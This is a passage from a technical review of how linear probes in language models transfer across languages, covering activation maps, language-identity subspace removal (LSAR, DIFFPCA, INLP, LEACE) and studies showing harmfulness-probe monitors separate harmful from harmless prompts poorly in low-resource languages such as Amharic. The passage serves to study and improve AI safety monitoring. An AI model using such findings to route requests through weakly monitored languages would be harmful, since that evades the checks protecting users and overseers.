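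The same measurements for mapping Khmer into the English space weaken the case. The number of directions also fell, from 103 to 97, although English is supposed to be the noisier language. The participation ratio rose from 15.9 to 18.1. Whichever language was mapped, the ratio moved towards that of the destination language, as the method itself would cause it to do, because every mapped activation is a weighted sum of the destination language's training activations. None of these figures shows that the directions lost in mapping were noise for the probe.

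By the same derivation as before, a Khmer probe applied to mapped English activations is an English probe trained to reproduce the Khmer probe's scores on the training questions. The Khmer probe gets nearly all of those questions right, so the resulting English probe should be about as accurate as an ordinary one. English probes are more accurate on English than Khmer probes are on Khmer, so this simpler explanation accounts for the result without any noise removal. To support the denoising explanation, the Khmer probe would have to be more accurate on mapped English than an English probe is on unmapped English.

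Mapped activations sometimes beat the language's own probes, often when they were mapped to a better-resourced language. In Qwen2.5-14B, the best result came from a Chinese probe for Malay (88.64%), a Malay probe for Khmer (88.15%), and a Thai probe for Lao (86.64%). Removing noise by mapping to a language with less training text can't explain these results. One possible reason is that a probe's graded scores carry more information than plain labels, since they separate clear cases from borderline ones. Selection may also have inflated the figures, because each is the best of many noisy results over many layers and several languages.

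The small number of training questions also limits the map's rank (the number of independent directions in its output), which can't exceed the number of pairs. Xiao and colleagues report about 480 pairs, but the limit could be 960 if each of those pairs is a question with its reversed-premise counterpart, as their 80–20 split of 1,200 questions would suggest. Either way, the map deletes most of the 3,584 dimensions and keeps those in which the task's questions vary, including the difference between true and false premises.

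This limit probably matters less than the copied labels. For the claims Ahmad and colleagues studied, the uncovered directions made up less than 2% of a new activation. If false-premise questions are similar, the map deletes little of the activation. Fitting the map on an equally small set of unrelated parallel sentences would separate the two effects, because the rank would be the same but the sentences would carry no information about premises.

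### Rotations between separately trained models

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) fitted maps between small models on general text, then tested the maps on a task that was not used to fit them. Each model was trained on a single language and had 12 layers, with activations of 768 numbers. Two such models share no weights, vocabulary or training text, so an activation from the English model has to be mapped into the German model's activation space before the German model can use it.

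For each of 36 language pairs, the study fitted three kinds of map on about 4,000 parallel sentences: a Procrustes rotation, an unrestricted linear map with a constant, and a small neural network. It then mapped about 1,000 new sentences and checked whether each one's nearest activation in the other model belonged to the correct translation.

| Map (final layer) | Correct translation found | Mean squared error |
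|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.689 |
| Unrestricted linear map | 81.4% | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.456 |

The rotation did better at retrieval even though the unrestricted linear map was fitted with more pairs than dimensions and a penalty on large weights, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the result. Zhou and colleagues, who measured closeness by cosine similarity, suggest that the rotation does better because it preserves angles. A linear probe doesn't depend on angles in that way, and the unrestricted map came closer to the target activations on average. The study doesn't test probes, so it doesn't show which map would work better for them.

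They also tested whether the German model could use a rotated English activation. They ran the English model on a prompt such as "The capital of France is", rotated its activation at the word "France", and substituted it for another country's activation in a German prompt. This made the capital of the English prompt's country a more likely answer in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for activations from the German model itself and about 50% for random ones. Across five target languages, rotated activations had this effect in 66% to 85% of cases.

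The rotations were fitted on ordinary parallel sentences, so they can't have been fitted to the relation between countries and capitals. The result is therefore better evidence of a shared geometry than one from a map fitted on the probe's own questions. But the test is fairly lenient. It counts any rise in probability as a success, even if the model's answer stays the same, and the starting layer for each language was chosen partly to favor the rotation. With a fixed starting layer, the English–German figure was 79.7%.

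Languages are easier to align within one multilingual model than across monolingual models, because they already share one set of coordinates and, in the middle layers of XLM-R, their activations vary along nearly the same directions. Monolingual models can learn similarly shaped representations of different languages without joint training, but a probe inside one multilingual model may need hardly any rotation.

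The rotation also left large errors. At layer 8, for English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, the remaining error was 79% to 93% as large as the target activations. Measured by squared length, 88% to 93% of this error lay outside the ten directions in which the target activations varied most. Zhou and colleagues argue that the model makes little use of the directions containing this error. That may be true for naming capitals, but training a probe favors whichever directions separate the classes, even if the activations vary little along them, so a probe could fail after a rotation that works well for retrieval.

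## In low-resource languages, is the concept signal shifted or weaker?

Centering can make an English probe work in Swahili if the Swahili scores have all shifted by a similar amount, but not if harmful and harmless texts get similar scores. In 2026 studies of harmfulness probes in low-resource languages, Aziz and colleagues found that scores had mostly shifted, while Balani and Panda found that scores for harmful and harmless texts overlapped. The studies used different prompts, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

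### What the best threshold could achieve

Centering doesn't change a fixed linear probe's AUROC within a language, so that AUROC limits how much accuracy centering can restore. The table shows the limit for a balanced test set, assuming scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread.

| AUROC | Accuracy with the best threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% |
| 0.95 | 88% |
| 0.85 | 77% |
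| 0.79 | 72% |
| 0.56 | 54% |

An AUROC of 0.85 sounds high, but even a perfect threshold would misclassify almost a quarter of the texts.

Scores can also shift and overlap more at the same time. In the earlier worked example, English positives averaged +1 and negatives −1, and the probe was 98% accurate. Suppose that in another language the spread is the same and negatives still average −1, but positives average only 0. Accuracy at the old threshold falls to 74%. The mean of a balanced sample is now −0.5, and subtracting it raises accuracy to 84%, the most any threshold can achieve. Accuracy remains 14 points below English because the gap between the classes has halved.

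### The case for displaced scores

Aziz and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B in 23 languages, six of them low-resource (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). The harmful prompts came from three collections of dangerous requests, and the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Most of the translations came from Google Translate. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts.

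The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average last-token activations of harmful and harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages, computed at one middle layer per model. A prompt's score is the component of its activation along that direction. The score separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance. Yet in all three models, harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

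Aziz and colleagues describe the low-resource scores as smaller in magnitude, with the clearest drop for harmful prompts. A pure offset would have lowered harmless scores by the same amount, so the gap between the classes seems to have narrowed as well, as in the example above. The AUROC can stay high if the spread within each class also shrinks.

They reset the threshold to the value with the best F1 score on a few labelled prompts from the target language. One or two prompts per class often improved F1 on unseen prompts, especially for Qwen and Llama, whose original thresholds fitted worst. With so few labels, keeping the high-resource direction and moving its threshold usually worked better than estimating a new direction from the same prompts. We would expect this if the high-resource direction still ranks prompts well.

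The repair was less successful in Llama. Aziz and colleagues also built a classifier that combines up to ten directions, and averaged its F1 over the six low-resource languages and over budgets of 0 to 64 labelled prompts per class. The best averages were 0.90 for Gemma, 0.82 for Qwen and 0.72 for Llama. Llama's average is barely better than the F1 of 0.70 that labelling every prompt in this test set harmful would give.

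Training examples from one low-resource language sometimes helped in another. When examples from a single low-resource language were added to the training data, Gemma's average F1 was 0.912 in that language and 0.908 in the other five. This suggests that Gemma's scores are shifted in a similar way in all six. Llama's F1 was 0.804 in the added language but only 0.628 in the other five, so a Llama correction for Swahili, for example, may not be safe to reuse for Khmer.

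Machine translation doesn't seem to explain the good results. The best Gemma classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 0.933 on MultiJail, where native speakers translated the harmful prompts, and 0.902 on IndoSafety, where native speakers of Indonesian and related regional languages wrote or edited them. But the harmless prompts were still everyday instructions. The classifiers did worst on topics such as privacy leaks and misleading information, where harmful requests use less obviously dangerous words than requests for weapons do. That could mean the probe relies partly on wording.

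### Centering or a few labels?

No study appears to have compared unlabelled centering with few-label calibration on the same probe. Aziz and colleagues didn't test centering, and Xiao and colleagues tested it but didn't tune thresholds on a few target-language labels. But we can estimate how the two methods would compare.

If a probe has an AUROC of 0.85 in some language, the class means are about 1.5 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between one harmful and one harmless example typically misses the best position by 0.7 standard deviations. With five examples per class, the typical error falls to 0.3. The mean of several hundred unlabelled texts has much less random error, but it depends on the mix of classes. If the English sample is balanced and only 1% of the target sample is harmful, centering misses by 0.7 standard deviations however much text we add. Centering should therefore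 work better when a balanced sample is available, and a handful of labelled examples should work better when the only text is ordinary user traffic.

Relying on only a few labels is risky in any one deployment, however. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* set thresholds so that a reliability guarantee would hold 90% of the time. With 20 labels per language, the average rate was on target, but the standard deviation across random samples was 6 percentage points. It fell to about 3 points with 100 labels and 2 points with 200. The labeled examples also have to resemble the text that the classifier will be used on. When the thresholds came from a benchmark's official development set, the rate on the test set was only 80% for Moroccan Arabic, while random splits of the same data gave 90%.

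*Shared Doubt* suggests temperature scaling or isotonic regression, both of which need labels, for probes that are poorly calibrated in a new language. Temperature scaling can't correct an offset because it divides every score by the same positive number, so a score above zero stays above zero and the probe's yes-or-no decisions don't change. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function from scores to probabilities, which can move the threshold.

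Some evidence from speech suggests that a threshold can transfer without labelled positives from the target language. *Language Orthogonalization of Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Parkinson's Detection* (2026) chose thresholds on the training languages to detect a set share of patients. With uncorrected features, the probes detected fewer patients than intended in the test language. After a correction that removes language information, the thresholds transferred, even though no patients from the test language were used to train the probes or choose the thresholds. That correction differs from centering, and speech encoders may behave differently from language models.

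Labels can also be used to check whether moving the threshold is worthwhile. A hundred labelled Swahili prompts give a rough AUROC for the English probe, whereas the language mean used for centering contains no information about how much the classes overlap.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Balani and Panda argue that the high AUROCs in the 23-language study depend on harmless prompts that are easy to recognize. Everyday instructions differ from dangerous requests in vocabulary, style and length, so a probe could do well without detecting harm itself. In their own easy dataset, which also used Alpaca, a classifier given only prompt length had an AUROC of 0.688.

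Balani and Panda's harder dataset comes from XSTest, a set of 450 short English questions designed to catch models that refuse harmless requests. They use its 200 contrast prompts as the harmful class but mistakenly describe them as safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) explain that this description fits the 250 main prompts, such as how to "kill a Python process". The 200 contrast prompts are clearly unsafe and come from small edits to the safe ones, such as "kill a person". The class sizes in the probing experiment match this design, so the mistake is probably in the description and not in the data.

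Balani and Panda trained a logistic regression probe on the English prompts and tested it on translations into nine languages, made by a small version of NLLB-200. The table shows the probe's AUROC. The last column gives the chrF score, which measures how much the character sequences in each language's hard prompts, translated back into English, overlap with those in the originals (100 is a perfect match).

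| Language | Resource level | Easy, Qwen2.5-7B | Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | Hard, Aya-Expanse-8B | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | High | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 72.8 |
| Spanish | High | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 76.6 |
| Mandarin | High | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 62.4 |
| Vietnamese | Medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 | 67.6 |
| Arabic | Medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 | 67.7 |
| Hindi | Medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 | 72.0 |
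| Telugu | Low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 | 68.6 |
| Swahili | Low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 | 61.9 |
| Amharic | Low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 | 55.5 |

The probe ranked the easy prompts almost perfectly in every language. On the hard prompts, its ranking stayed good in high-resource languages but became much worse in Telugu and Swahili. In Amharic, the 95% confidence interval for Qwen (0.496 to 0.601) includes chance.

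For a fixed linear probe, neither centering nor choosing a new threshold from labels can restore any of this lost AUROC. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, the best threshold on a balanced set of hard prompts would give about 71% accuracy in Swahili and 54% in Amharic. In Amharic, a monitor with a corrected threshold might still separate flagrant requests from everyday ones, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a question about killing a process from one about killing a person.

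Balani and Panda conclude that the model's representation of harm degrades in low-resource languages. Their results don't establish this, because they never trained a probe on Amharic activations. The model could instead represent harm along a different direction in Amharic.

Besides the harmless class, the harmful prompts and the probed layer also change between the easy and hard sets. The harmful prompts in the easy set come from AdvBench, a collection of blunt instructions, while those in the hard set come from XSTest. In Qwen, the probe used layer 13 for the easy prompts and layer 23 of 28 for the hard ones. Xiao and colleagues found that transfer declines towards the output, so part of the drop may come from using a later layer. These differences affect the size of each drop more than the ranking of languages on the hard prompts, since the prompts and layer were the same for all nine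 languages.

Even that ranking may favor high-resource languages, because the probe was trained on the English original of every test prompt. A French translation's activation may be so close to the original's that the probe gives it the score it memorized for the original. If the activations of Amharic translations are further from those of their originals, this memorization helps them less.

### Could translation or tokenization explain the drop?

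Balani and Panda used back-translation scores (chrF) to test whether bad translations explain the low scores in Telugu, Swahili and Amharic. On Qwen, languages with lower chrF had larger drops in AUROC (a correlation of −0.75), but this was mostly due to Amharic. Without Amharic, the correlation was −0.46 and no longer statistically significant. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all have a chrF of about 68, yet AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Resource level still predicted the drop after Balani and Panda controlled for chrF (a partial correlation of about 0.7 in both models).

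However, chrF is a poor check for these prompts. It scores the whole sentence, while the label of an XSTest prompt often depends on one word. Many of the harmless prompts use idioms or wordplay. A literal Amharic translation of "kill time" could turn a harmless question into one about killing, but a literal translation back into English would restore the idiom, so the mistranslated prompt would get a high chrF. Translations into high-resource languages are more likely to be correct, so this kind of error could produce the same pattern as a weak representation. Native speakers could test for this by checking whether each translated prompt still matches its label.

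Tokenization is another possible explanation for the drop in AUROC. For each English word, the Qwen tokenizer needs about one token in Mandarin but eight in Telugu, and splitting a word into many pieces may make its meaning harder for the model to assemble. Languages with more tokens per word tended to lose more AUROC (a correlation of 0.59 for Qwen and 0.72 for Aya). When Balani and Panda controlled for tokenization and chrF, resource level no longer significantly predicted the drop in either model. Tokenization wasn't a significant predictor either when they controlled for resource level and chrF. Hindi doesn't fit the tokenization explanation, since Qwen uses slightly more tokens per word for Hindi than for Amharic, but Hindi lost only 0.069 AUROC.

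The English probe ranks the hard prompts badly in three low-resource languages, but nine languages are too few to determine why, because the three possible explanations overlap so much.

*Minionese* (2026), a benchmark study of multilingual safety, found a similar but milder gradient. Harmful and harmless prompts were less separated in languages with fewer resources, but linear probes could still detect harmfulness in all but the lowest-resource languages. The main problem may therefore be displacement in mid-resource languages and real overlap between harmful and harmless prompts in the lowest-resource ones.

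### Culturally localized prompts in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* avoids some of the translation problems. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of harmful questions, then wrote a second version of each question that suited the local language and culture. The study compared activations at layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

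Its main measure starts with the difference between the mean activations of unsafe and safe English prompts. It computes the same difference in the target language and asks how much of the English one is present there:

retained share = (r_en · r_target) / (r_en · r_en)

A retained share of 10% means the gap between unsafe and safe prompts, measured along the English direction, is a tenth of its size in English. A constant language offset shifts both kinds of prompt equally and doesn't change the gap, so centering would leave the retained share unchanged.

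For literal translations, the share was below 10% in eleven of the twelve model-language pairs, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Localizing the prompts never changed the share by more than about 3 percentage points, so cultural phrasing wasn't the main obstacle.

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the concept signal is severely weakened. If the gap between the classes in the earlier example shrank to a tenth of its size while the spread stayed the same, the AUROC would fall from 0.998 to 0.61. The study doesn't report AUROC in the African languages, so we can't check whether this happened. But Aziz and colleagues found much better separation in Swahili and Amharic with the same versions of Qwen and Llama.

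The choice of safe prompts may explain the conflict. Aziz and colleagues translated one set of harmless prompts into every language. The African-language study took its safe English prompts from a safety dataset, its safe Twi prompts from a collection of parallel sentences, and those in the other languages from multilingual instruction data. In each language, the difference between mean activations on unsafe and safe prompts therefore mixes harmfulness with the style and topic of a particular dataset. If much of the English difference reflects the source of the prompts, another language would retain little of it even if the model encoded harm just as strongly in that language.

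The same design weakens another of the study's claims. The differences for literal and localized prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996, which the study interprets as close agreement in meaning. But both differences are computed by subtracting the same safe mean. If the safe texts are very unlike the harmful questions, the two differences will point in nearly the same direction whatever the questions mean.

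### Probes that fail in their own language

These harmfulness studies lack a well-trained probe in each target language for comparison. Training one doesn't guarantee a usable reference point, since the agreement probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic performed below chance in Rahbar's experiment. All seventeen probes in that experiment used activations at the verb from the middle layer of XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual model from Meta.

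Those four failures affect 116 of the 272 ordered source-target pairs among the seventeen languages, leaving only 156 in which the probes for both languages worked. In 64 of the affected pairs, the target is one of the four languages, so the transfer accuracy has no valid reference point.

The share of the gap recovered is also meaningless when the reference fails. Suppose an English probe gets 55% on Hindi and a correction raises that to 60%. With Rahbar's Hindi accuracy of 37.5% as the reference, the formula gives −29%, even though accuracy improved.

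Turkish and Arabic scored above 49%, so the probe may simply have been guessing in those two languages. With about 120 test items, the standard error is roughly 4.6 percentage points, so Urdu's 43.3% is also compatible with guessing. Hindi's 37.5% is harder to explain by chance. The probe may have learned a pattern in the training sentences that tended to reverse in the test sentences.

Rahbar can't say whether the failures come from too little pretraining text, the way the tokenizer splits long word forms, or a real difference in how the model encodes agreement. Another layer or token position might have worked. Some of the failures are in Hindi and Arabic, which are medium-resource rather than low-resource languages.

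*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) uses a more informative design for probes that predict whether a model will solve a problem. For each target language, it compares a probe trained on English, one trained on several languages and one trained on the target language, and it reports AUROC separately from calibration. With hard prompts checked by native speakers, the same design could help distinguish a rotated harmfulness direction in Amharic from a weak signal.

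## How is a language-identity subspace found and projected out?

Centering requires knowing which language each input is in, a limitation that Libovický and colleagues raise in their conclusions. Projection removal estimates a small set of directions along which languages differ (the language-identity subspace) and removes every activation's component in that subspace. Once the directions are known, it can be applied without knowing the input's language. But it changes the probe's direction, so it can alter how the probe ranks texts within a language.

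### What projection does to a probe

Suppose the columns of a matrix U are r directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The part of an activation h inside their subspace is UUᵀh, and projection removal subtracts it:

h′ = h − UUᵀh

As with the linear maps, a probe with new weights gives the same scores on the unprojected activations as the original probe gives on the projected ones. The new weights are (I − UUᵀ)w, where I is the identity matrix, and the constant b stays the same. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) use this equivalence in *Null It Out* to see which of a text classifier's weights a projection changes most.

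If a probe has weights (2, 1, 2), removing the direction (1, 0, 0) changes them to (0, 1, 2). If the first activation coordinate is 5 higher in Thai than in English, the original weights make every Thai score 10 too high. The projection removes this entire error, and would do so even if the difference were 50. Projection requires only the direction in which the languages differ, whereas centering also requires a good estimate of how far apart they are.

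The new probe is also unaffected by differences in the first number between two Thai statements. Removing those differences raises AUROC within Thai if they were noise and lowers it if they helped to separate true statements from false ones. Centering the activations while keeping the probe fixed doesn't change AUROC within Thai.

Projection can also misplace the threshold in every language at once, including English. If the first number averages 3 in English, deleting it lowers the average English score by 6, and the old constant b no longer fits. One remedy is to set the removed component to its English average instead of to zero:

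h′ = h − UUᵀ(h − μ_en)

Another is to retrain the probe on projected English activations. Retraining also lets the probe make better use of the directions that remain.

### Directions from the language means

The simplest source for U is the set of language means. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations*, call their version LSAR. It needs text in each language but no translations:

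1. Compute the mean activation of each of L languages. Xie and colleagues used 10,000 web sentences per language.
2. Subtract the average of these means from each one, and make the results the columns of a matrix.
3. Apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the columns vary, in order of importance. Keep the first r.
4. Find the vector that represents what all the languages share, at right angles to those directions. Subtract it from the approximated means and repeat the decomposition.
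5. Use the resulting directions as U.

The largest useful r is L − 1, because two points lie on a line, three points lie in a plane, and so on. Step 4 makes the split between shared and language-specific content cleaner, but it doesn't change the projection. The old and new shared vectors differ only by a vector in the subspace, so both decompositions give the same subspace.

Xie and colleagues used Tatoeba to compare LSAR with centering. They matched sentences in 36 languages to their English translations by cosine similarity, and the table shows the percentage of correct matches. XLM is a predecessor of XLM-R, and LaBSE is a sentence encoder trained on translations.

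| Model | Raw | Centered | LSAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 37.5 | 39.6 | 44.6 |
| XLM | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.2 |
| XLM-R | 57.7 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| LaBSE | 95.5 | 95.6 | 95.5 |

With r = L − 1, centering and LSAR both make the language means equal on the web text used to estimate them, so equal means can't explain LSAR's advantage. The experiment doesn't distinguish between two possible reasons for it. One is that Tatoeba sentences differ from web text. If their language means are offset in the same directions but by a larger amount, centering subtracts too little, while projection removes the whole offset. The other is that LSAR also removes variation within each language along about 35 directions, and some of that variation may have been noise for matching sentences.

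LSAR's advantage over centering was smaller on XQuAD-R, a test where offsets matter most. The model must find the answers to a question in a pool that mixes eleven languages, so an offset can move all the answers in one language away from the question. For a multilingual BERT fine-tuned on questions in all eleven languages, average precision was 23.4% with raw vectors, 44.7% after centering and 45.9% with LSAR. LSAR's lead over centering was larger for a version fine-tuned only on English, which scored 28.6% with raw vectors, 35.4% after centering and 41.1% with LSAR.

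These tests show that projecting out a subspace estimated from unlabelled, untranslated text can remove much of the difference between languages, but none of them used a linear probe with a threshold.

### Directions from translation pairs

A language's mean activation doesn't reflect shifts that cancel out across sentences. Suppose translating from English into Thai moves half of the sentences by +3 along some axis and the other half by −3. Every sentence moves, but the English and Thai means are equal along that axis, so LSAR can't find it.

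DIFFPCA, which Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues introduce in *Beyond Accuracy*, looks for such movements:

1. Run the same texts through the model in every language.
2. For each text, average the activations of all its translations and subtract this average from each of them. What remains is how each language's version differs from the others.
3. Scale each of these differences to length 1, so that a few very large ones don't dominate.
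4. Apply principal component analysis to all the differences together, and keep the r directions along which they vary most.

Unlike LSAR, DIFFPCA needs parallel data, but it can find more than L − 1 directions. It isn't guaranteed to remove the offsets between languages, because the scaling in step 3 changes how much each text counts, and the directions with the most variation may not contain all the differences between the means.

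### Directions from repeated classifiers

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues developed to remove gender and other attributes from text representations, finds directions by training classifiers. Applied to language, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the language of each activation.
2. Project out the directions of its weights, which makes that classifier useless.
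3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common language.
5. Combine all the projections into one.

Gonen and colleagues (2020), in *It's not Greek to mBERT*, used INLP to split multilingual BERT's activations into a language-identity part, which lies inside the subspace INLP finds, and a remainder, which is left when that subspace is projected out.

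INLP can need many rounds. With word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds to reduce a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network could still separate them with 85.0% accuracy, because INLP only protects against linear classifiers.

They also compared ten INLP directions with ten chosen by hand, such as the difference between "she" and "he". A linear classifier's accuracy fell to 54.4% with the INLP directions removed, but only to 80.7% with the hand-picked ones removed. A difference between two individual words contains a lot besides gender, and most of that cancels in an average over thousands of words. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, got protection comparable to 35 rounds of INLP from a single projection, along the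 difference between the average vectors of the two classes.

### When can no linear classifier find the language?

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that the best linear classifier does no better than a constant guess at predicting language if and only if every language has the same mean activation. The theorem covers any linear classifier trained with a convex loss, including logistic regression.

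In one direction, the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, replacing every activation with its language's mean can't raise a linear classifier's average loss. If all the means are equal, this replacement makes every activation the same vector and the classifier's answer constant, so no linear classifier can beat the best constant guess. In the other direction, suppose the means differ and the classifier starts with zero weights. Moving the weights slightly along a difference between means lowers the logistic loss, so a constant guess wasn't optimal.

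"No better" here means that the loss is no lower; accuracy can still be above chance. Suppose an activation is a single number, with values 1, 1, 1 and −3 for four English texts and −1, −1, −1 and 3 for four Thai texts. Both languages average 0. A threshold at 0 classifies six of the eight texts correctly, but logistic regression trained on them gives the number a weight of zero and assigns each language a probability of 1/2.

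Two consequences follow for the methods in this report:

- Per-language centering moves every language mean to zero, so it meets the condition on the texts used to estimate the means.
- Projecting out every difference between the language means also meets it, because the projected means have nothing left to differ in. With eleven languages, this takes at most ten directions.

LSAR with r = L − 1 is therefore enough to stop a linear classifier from detecting language in the texts used to compute the means. A smaller r is usually not enough, and neither is subtracting only part of the projected component. Subtracting 90% of it leaves the means a tenth as far apart in those directions, and a classifier can compensate with larger weights.

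### LEACE

Many projections satisfy the theorem, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes activations least, measured by average squared distance. Applied to language labels, it has a closed formula and needs no repeated training:

r(h) = h − A⁺QA(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation over all languages combined, and A is a whitening matrix, which transforms activations so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Q projects a whitened activation onto the directions along which the whitened language means differ, and A⁺ undoes the whitening. LEACE subtracts the result from the original activation.

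A small example, adapted from one by Belrose and colleagues, shows how the methods differ. Each sentence is represented by two numbers. The first is 1 or −1, depending only on the sentence's meaning. The second is the first plus 1 if the sentence is in English, or the first minus 1 if it is in Thai.

| Sentence | Original | One round of INLP | Mean difference projected out | LEACE | Centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
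| English, meaning 1 | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| English, meaning −1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Thai, meaning 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Thai, meaning −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The best language classifier subtracts the first number from the second, which gives 1 for English and −1 for Thai. After INLP projects out that direction, the English and Thai means still differ, at 0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold can still identify the language of three of the four sentences. A second round of INLP would leave only zeros. Projecting out the difference between the original means, (0, 2), removes the language information in one step.

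LEACE also removes the language information, but it sets the second number to the value predicted from the first. A probe that uses only the second number would score every sentence 0 after the ordinary projection, but 1 or −1 after LEACE.

Rearranging the formula shows why the last two columns are identical. LEACE predicts the language from the activation by least squares and subtracts an offset based on that prediction. When the prediction is perfect, as it is here, the result is the same as centering each language and adding back the overall mean. Language is usually very easy to predict from activations, so LEACE may often behave much like centering that infers the language from the activation itself.

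Belrose and colleagues also derive a version for cases where the label is known, called Oracle LEACE. For language labels, its formula reduces to

h − μ_language + μ

which is per-language centering plus the overall mean. If we know each text's language, no other edit that equalizes the means, linear or not, changes the activations less on average.

LEACE can be much more efficient than INLP. Belrose and colleagues used both to remove part-of-speech information, with 18 categories, from BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier still did better than guessing the most common category. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) found a similar contrast for language identity in models that match images with text. LEACE reduced a language classifier's accuracy from at least 99% to chance,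 while INLP left it at 37% to 50% after deleting 128 directions.

The table compares the options for eleven languages.

| Method | Text needed to fit it | Language needed for each new input? | Directions deleted | Equal means on the fitting text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centering | Any text in each language | Yes | None | Yes |
| LSAR | Any text in each language | No | Up to 10 | Yes, with all 10 |
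| DIFFPCA | Parallel text | No | Any number | Not guaranteed |
| INLP | Any text in each language | No | Up to 11 per round | Only after enough rounds |
| LEACE | Any text in each language | No | Up to 10 | Yes |

### Removing ten directions from four models

Punglia and colleagues tested how much language information such subspaces contain in four models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, R1-Distill-7B (a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1) and GLM-Z1-9B. They derived the subspaces from activations on 7,500 competition problems in the MATH dataset, in English and machine translations into ten other languages. They tested the subspaces on MGSM, which has 250 grade-school problems that professionals had translated into the same languages. In both cases, they used the activation at the last token of the prompt.

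They first measured how much of the change between two translations lies inside the subspace. For a difference v between the activations of the same problem in two languages, this share is

|Uᵀv|² / |v|²

averaged over problems and all 55 pairs of languages. With ten directions, the share was lowest between 51% and 67% of the way through each model. At these lowest points on MGSM, the mean-based subspace (LSAR's construction, which Punglia and colleagues call MEAN-SVD) captured 24.0% to 44.8% of the variation, and DIFFPCA captured 29.6% to 46.2%. More than half of what changes in translation therefore lay outside either subspace.

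Adding directions helped only gradually. On held-out MATH problems, DIFFPCA captured 47.9% in Qwen2.5 with 10 directions, 56.5% with 20 and 74.0% with 100, compared with 2.8% for 100 random directions.

A stricter comparison used the ten directions along which activations vary most overall, found without language labels. In R1-Distill and GLM, these directions captured slightly more of the variation on MGSM than the mean-based subspace did (26.5% against 24.0%, and 34.6% against 32.8%). Capturing a large share of the variation therefore doesn't show that a subspace is specific to language, because translations also differ along directions in which activations vary generally.

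The next test was whether a classifier could still identify the language after the projection. A frozen classifier was trained on unedited activations and tested on projected ones, while a retrained classifier was both trained and tested on projected activations. Both were logistic regressions choosing among the eleven languages, so chance accuracy was about 9%. Before projection, accuracy was 100% in all four models.

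| Model | Frozen, mean-based | Frozen, DIFFPCA | Frozen, highest-variance directions | Lowest retrained accuracy in any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 99.93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 99.71% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 99.85% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 99.93% |

The results for the frozen classifier are for one middle layer per model, with ten directions deleted. In three of the four models, the projection disabled the frozen classifier, but a new one could identify the language almost perfectly at every layer, number of directions and strength tested. Deleting ten random directions left the frozen classifier at 100% accuracy.

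The frozen classifier's failure is weak evidence that the projection removed language information, because deleting the highest-variance directions, which were found without language labels, did as much damage. Part of the damage may also be a threshold problem. The projection deletes the overall mean's component inside the subspace, which shifts each language's score by a fixed amount, but the frozen classifier keeps its old constants. This could also explain why R1-Distill's frozen classifier was more accurate after deleting 100 DIFFPCA directions (99.5%) than after deleting ten (92.5%), if the extra shifts cancelled some of the earlier ones.

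### Why the retrained classifier still works

The retrained classifier's results seem to contradict the theorem. Projecting out ten mean-based directions is enough to remove every difference between eleven language means, so a retrained classifier should do no better than chance.

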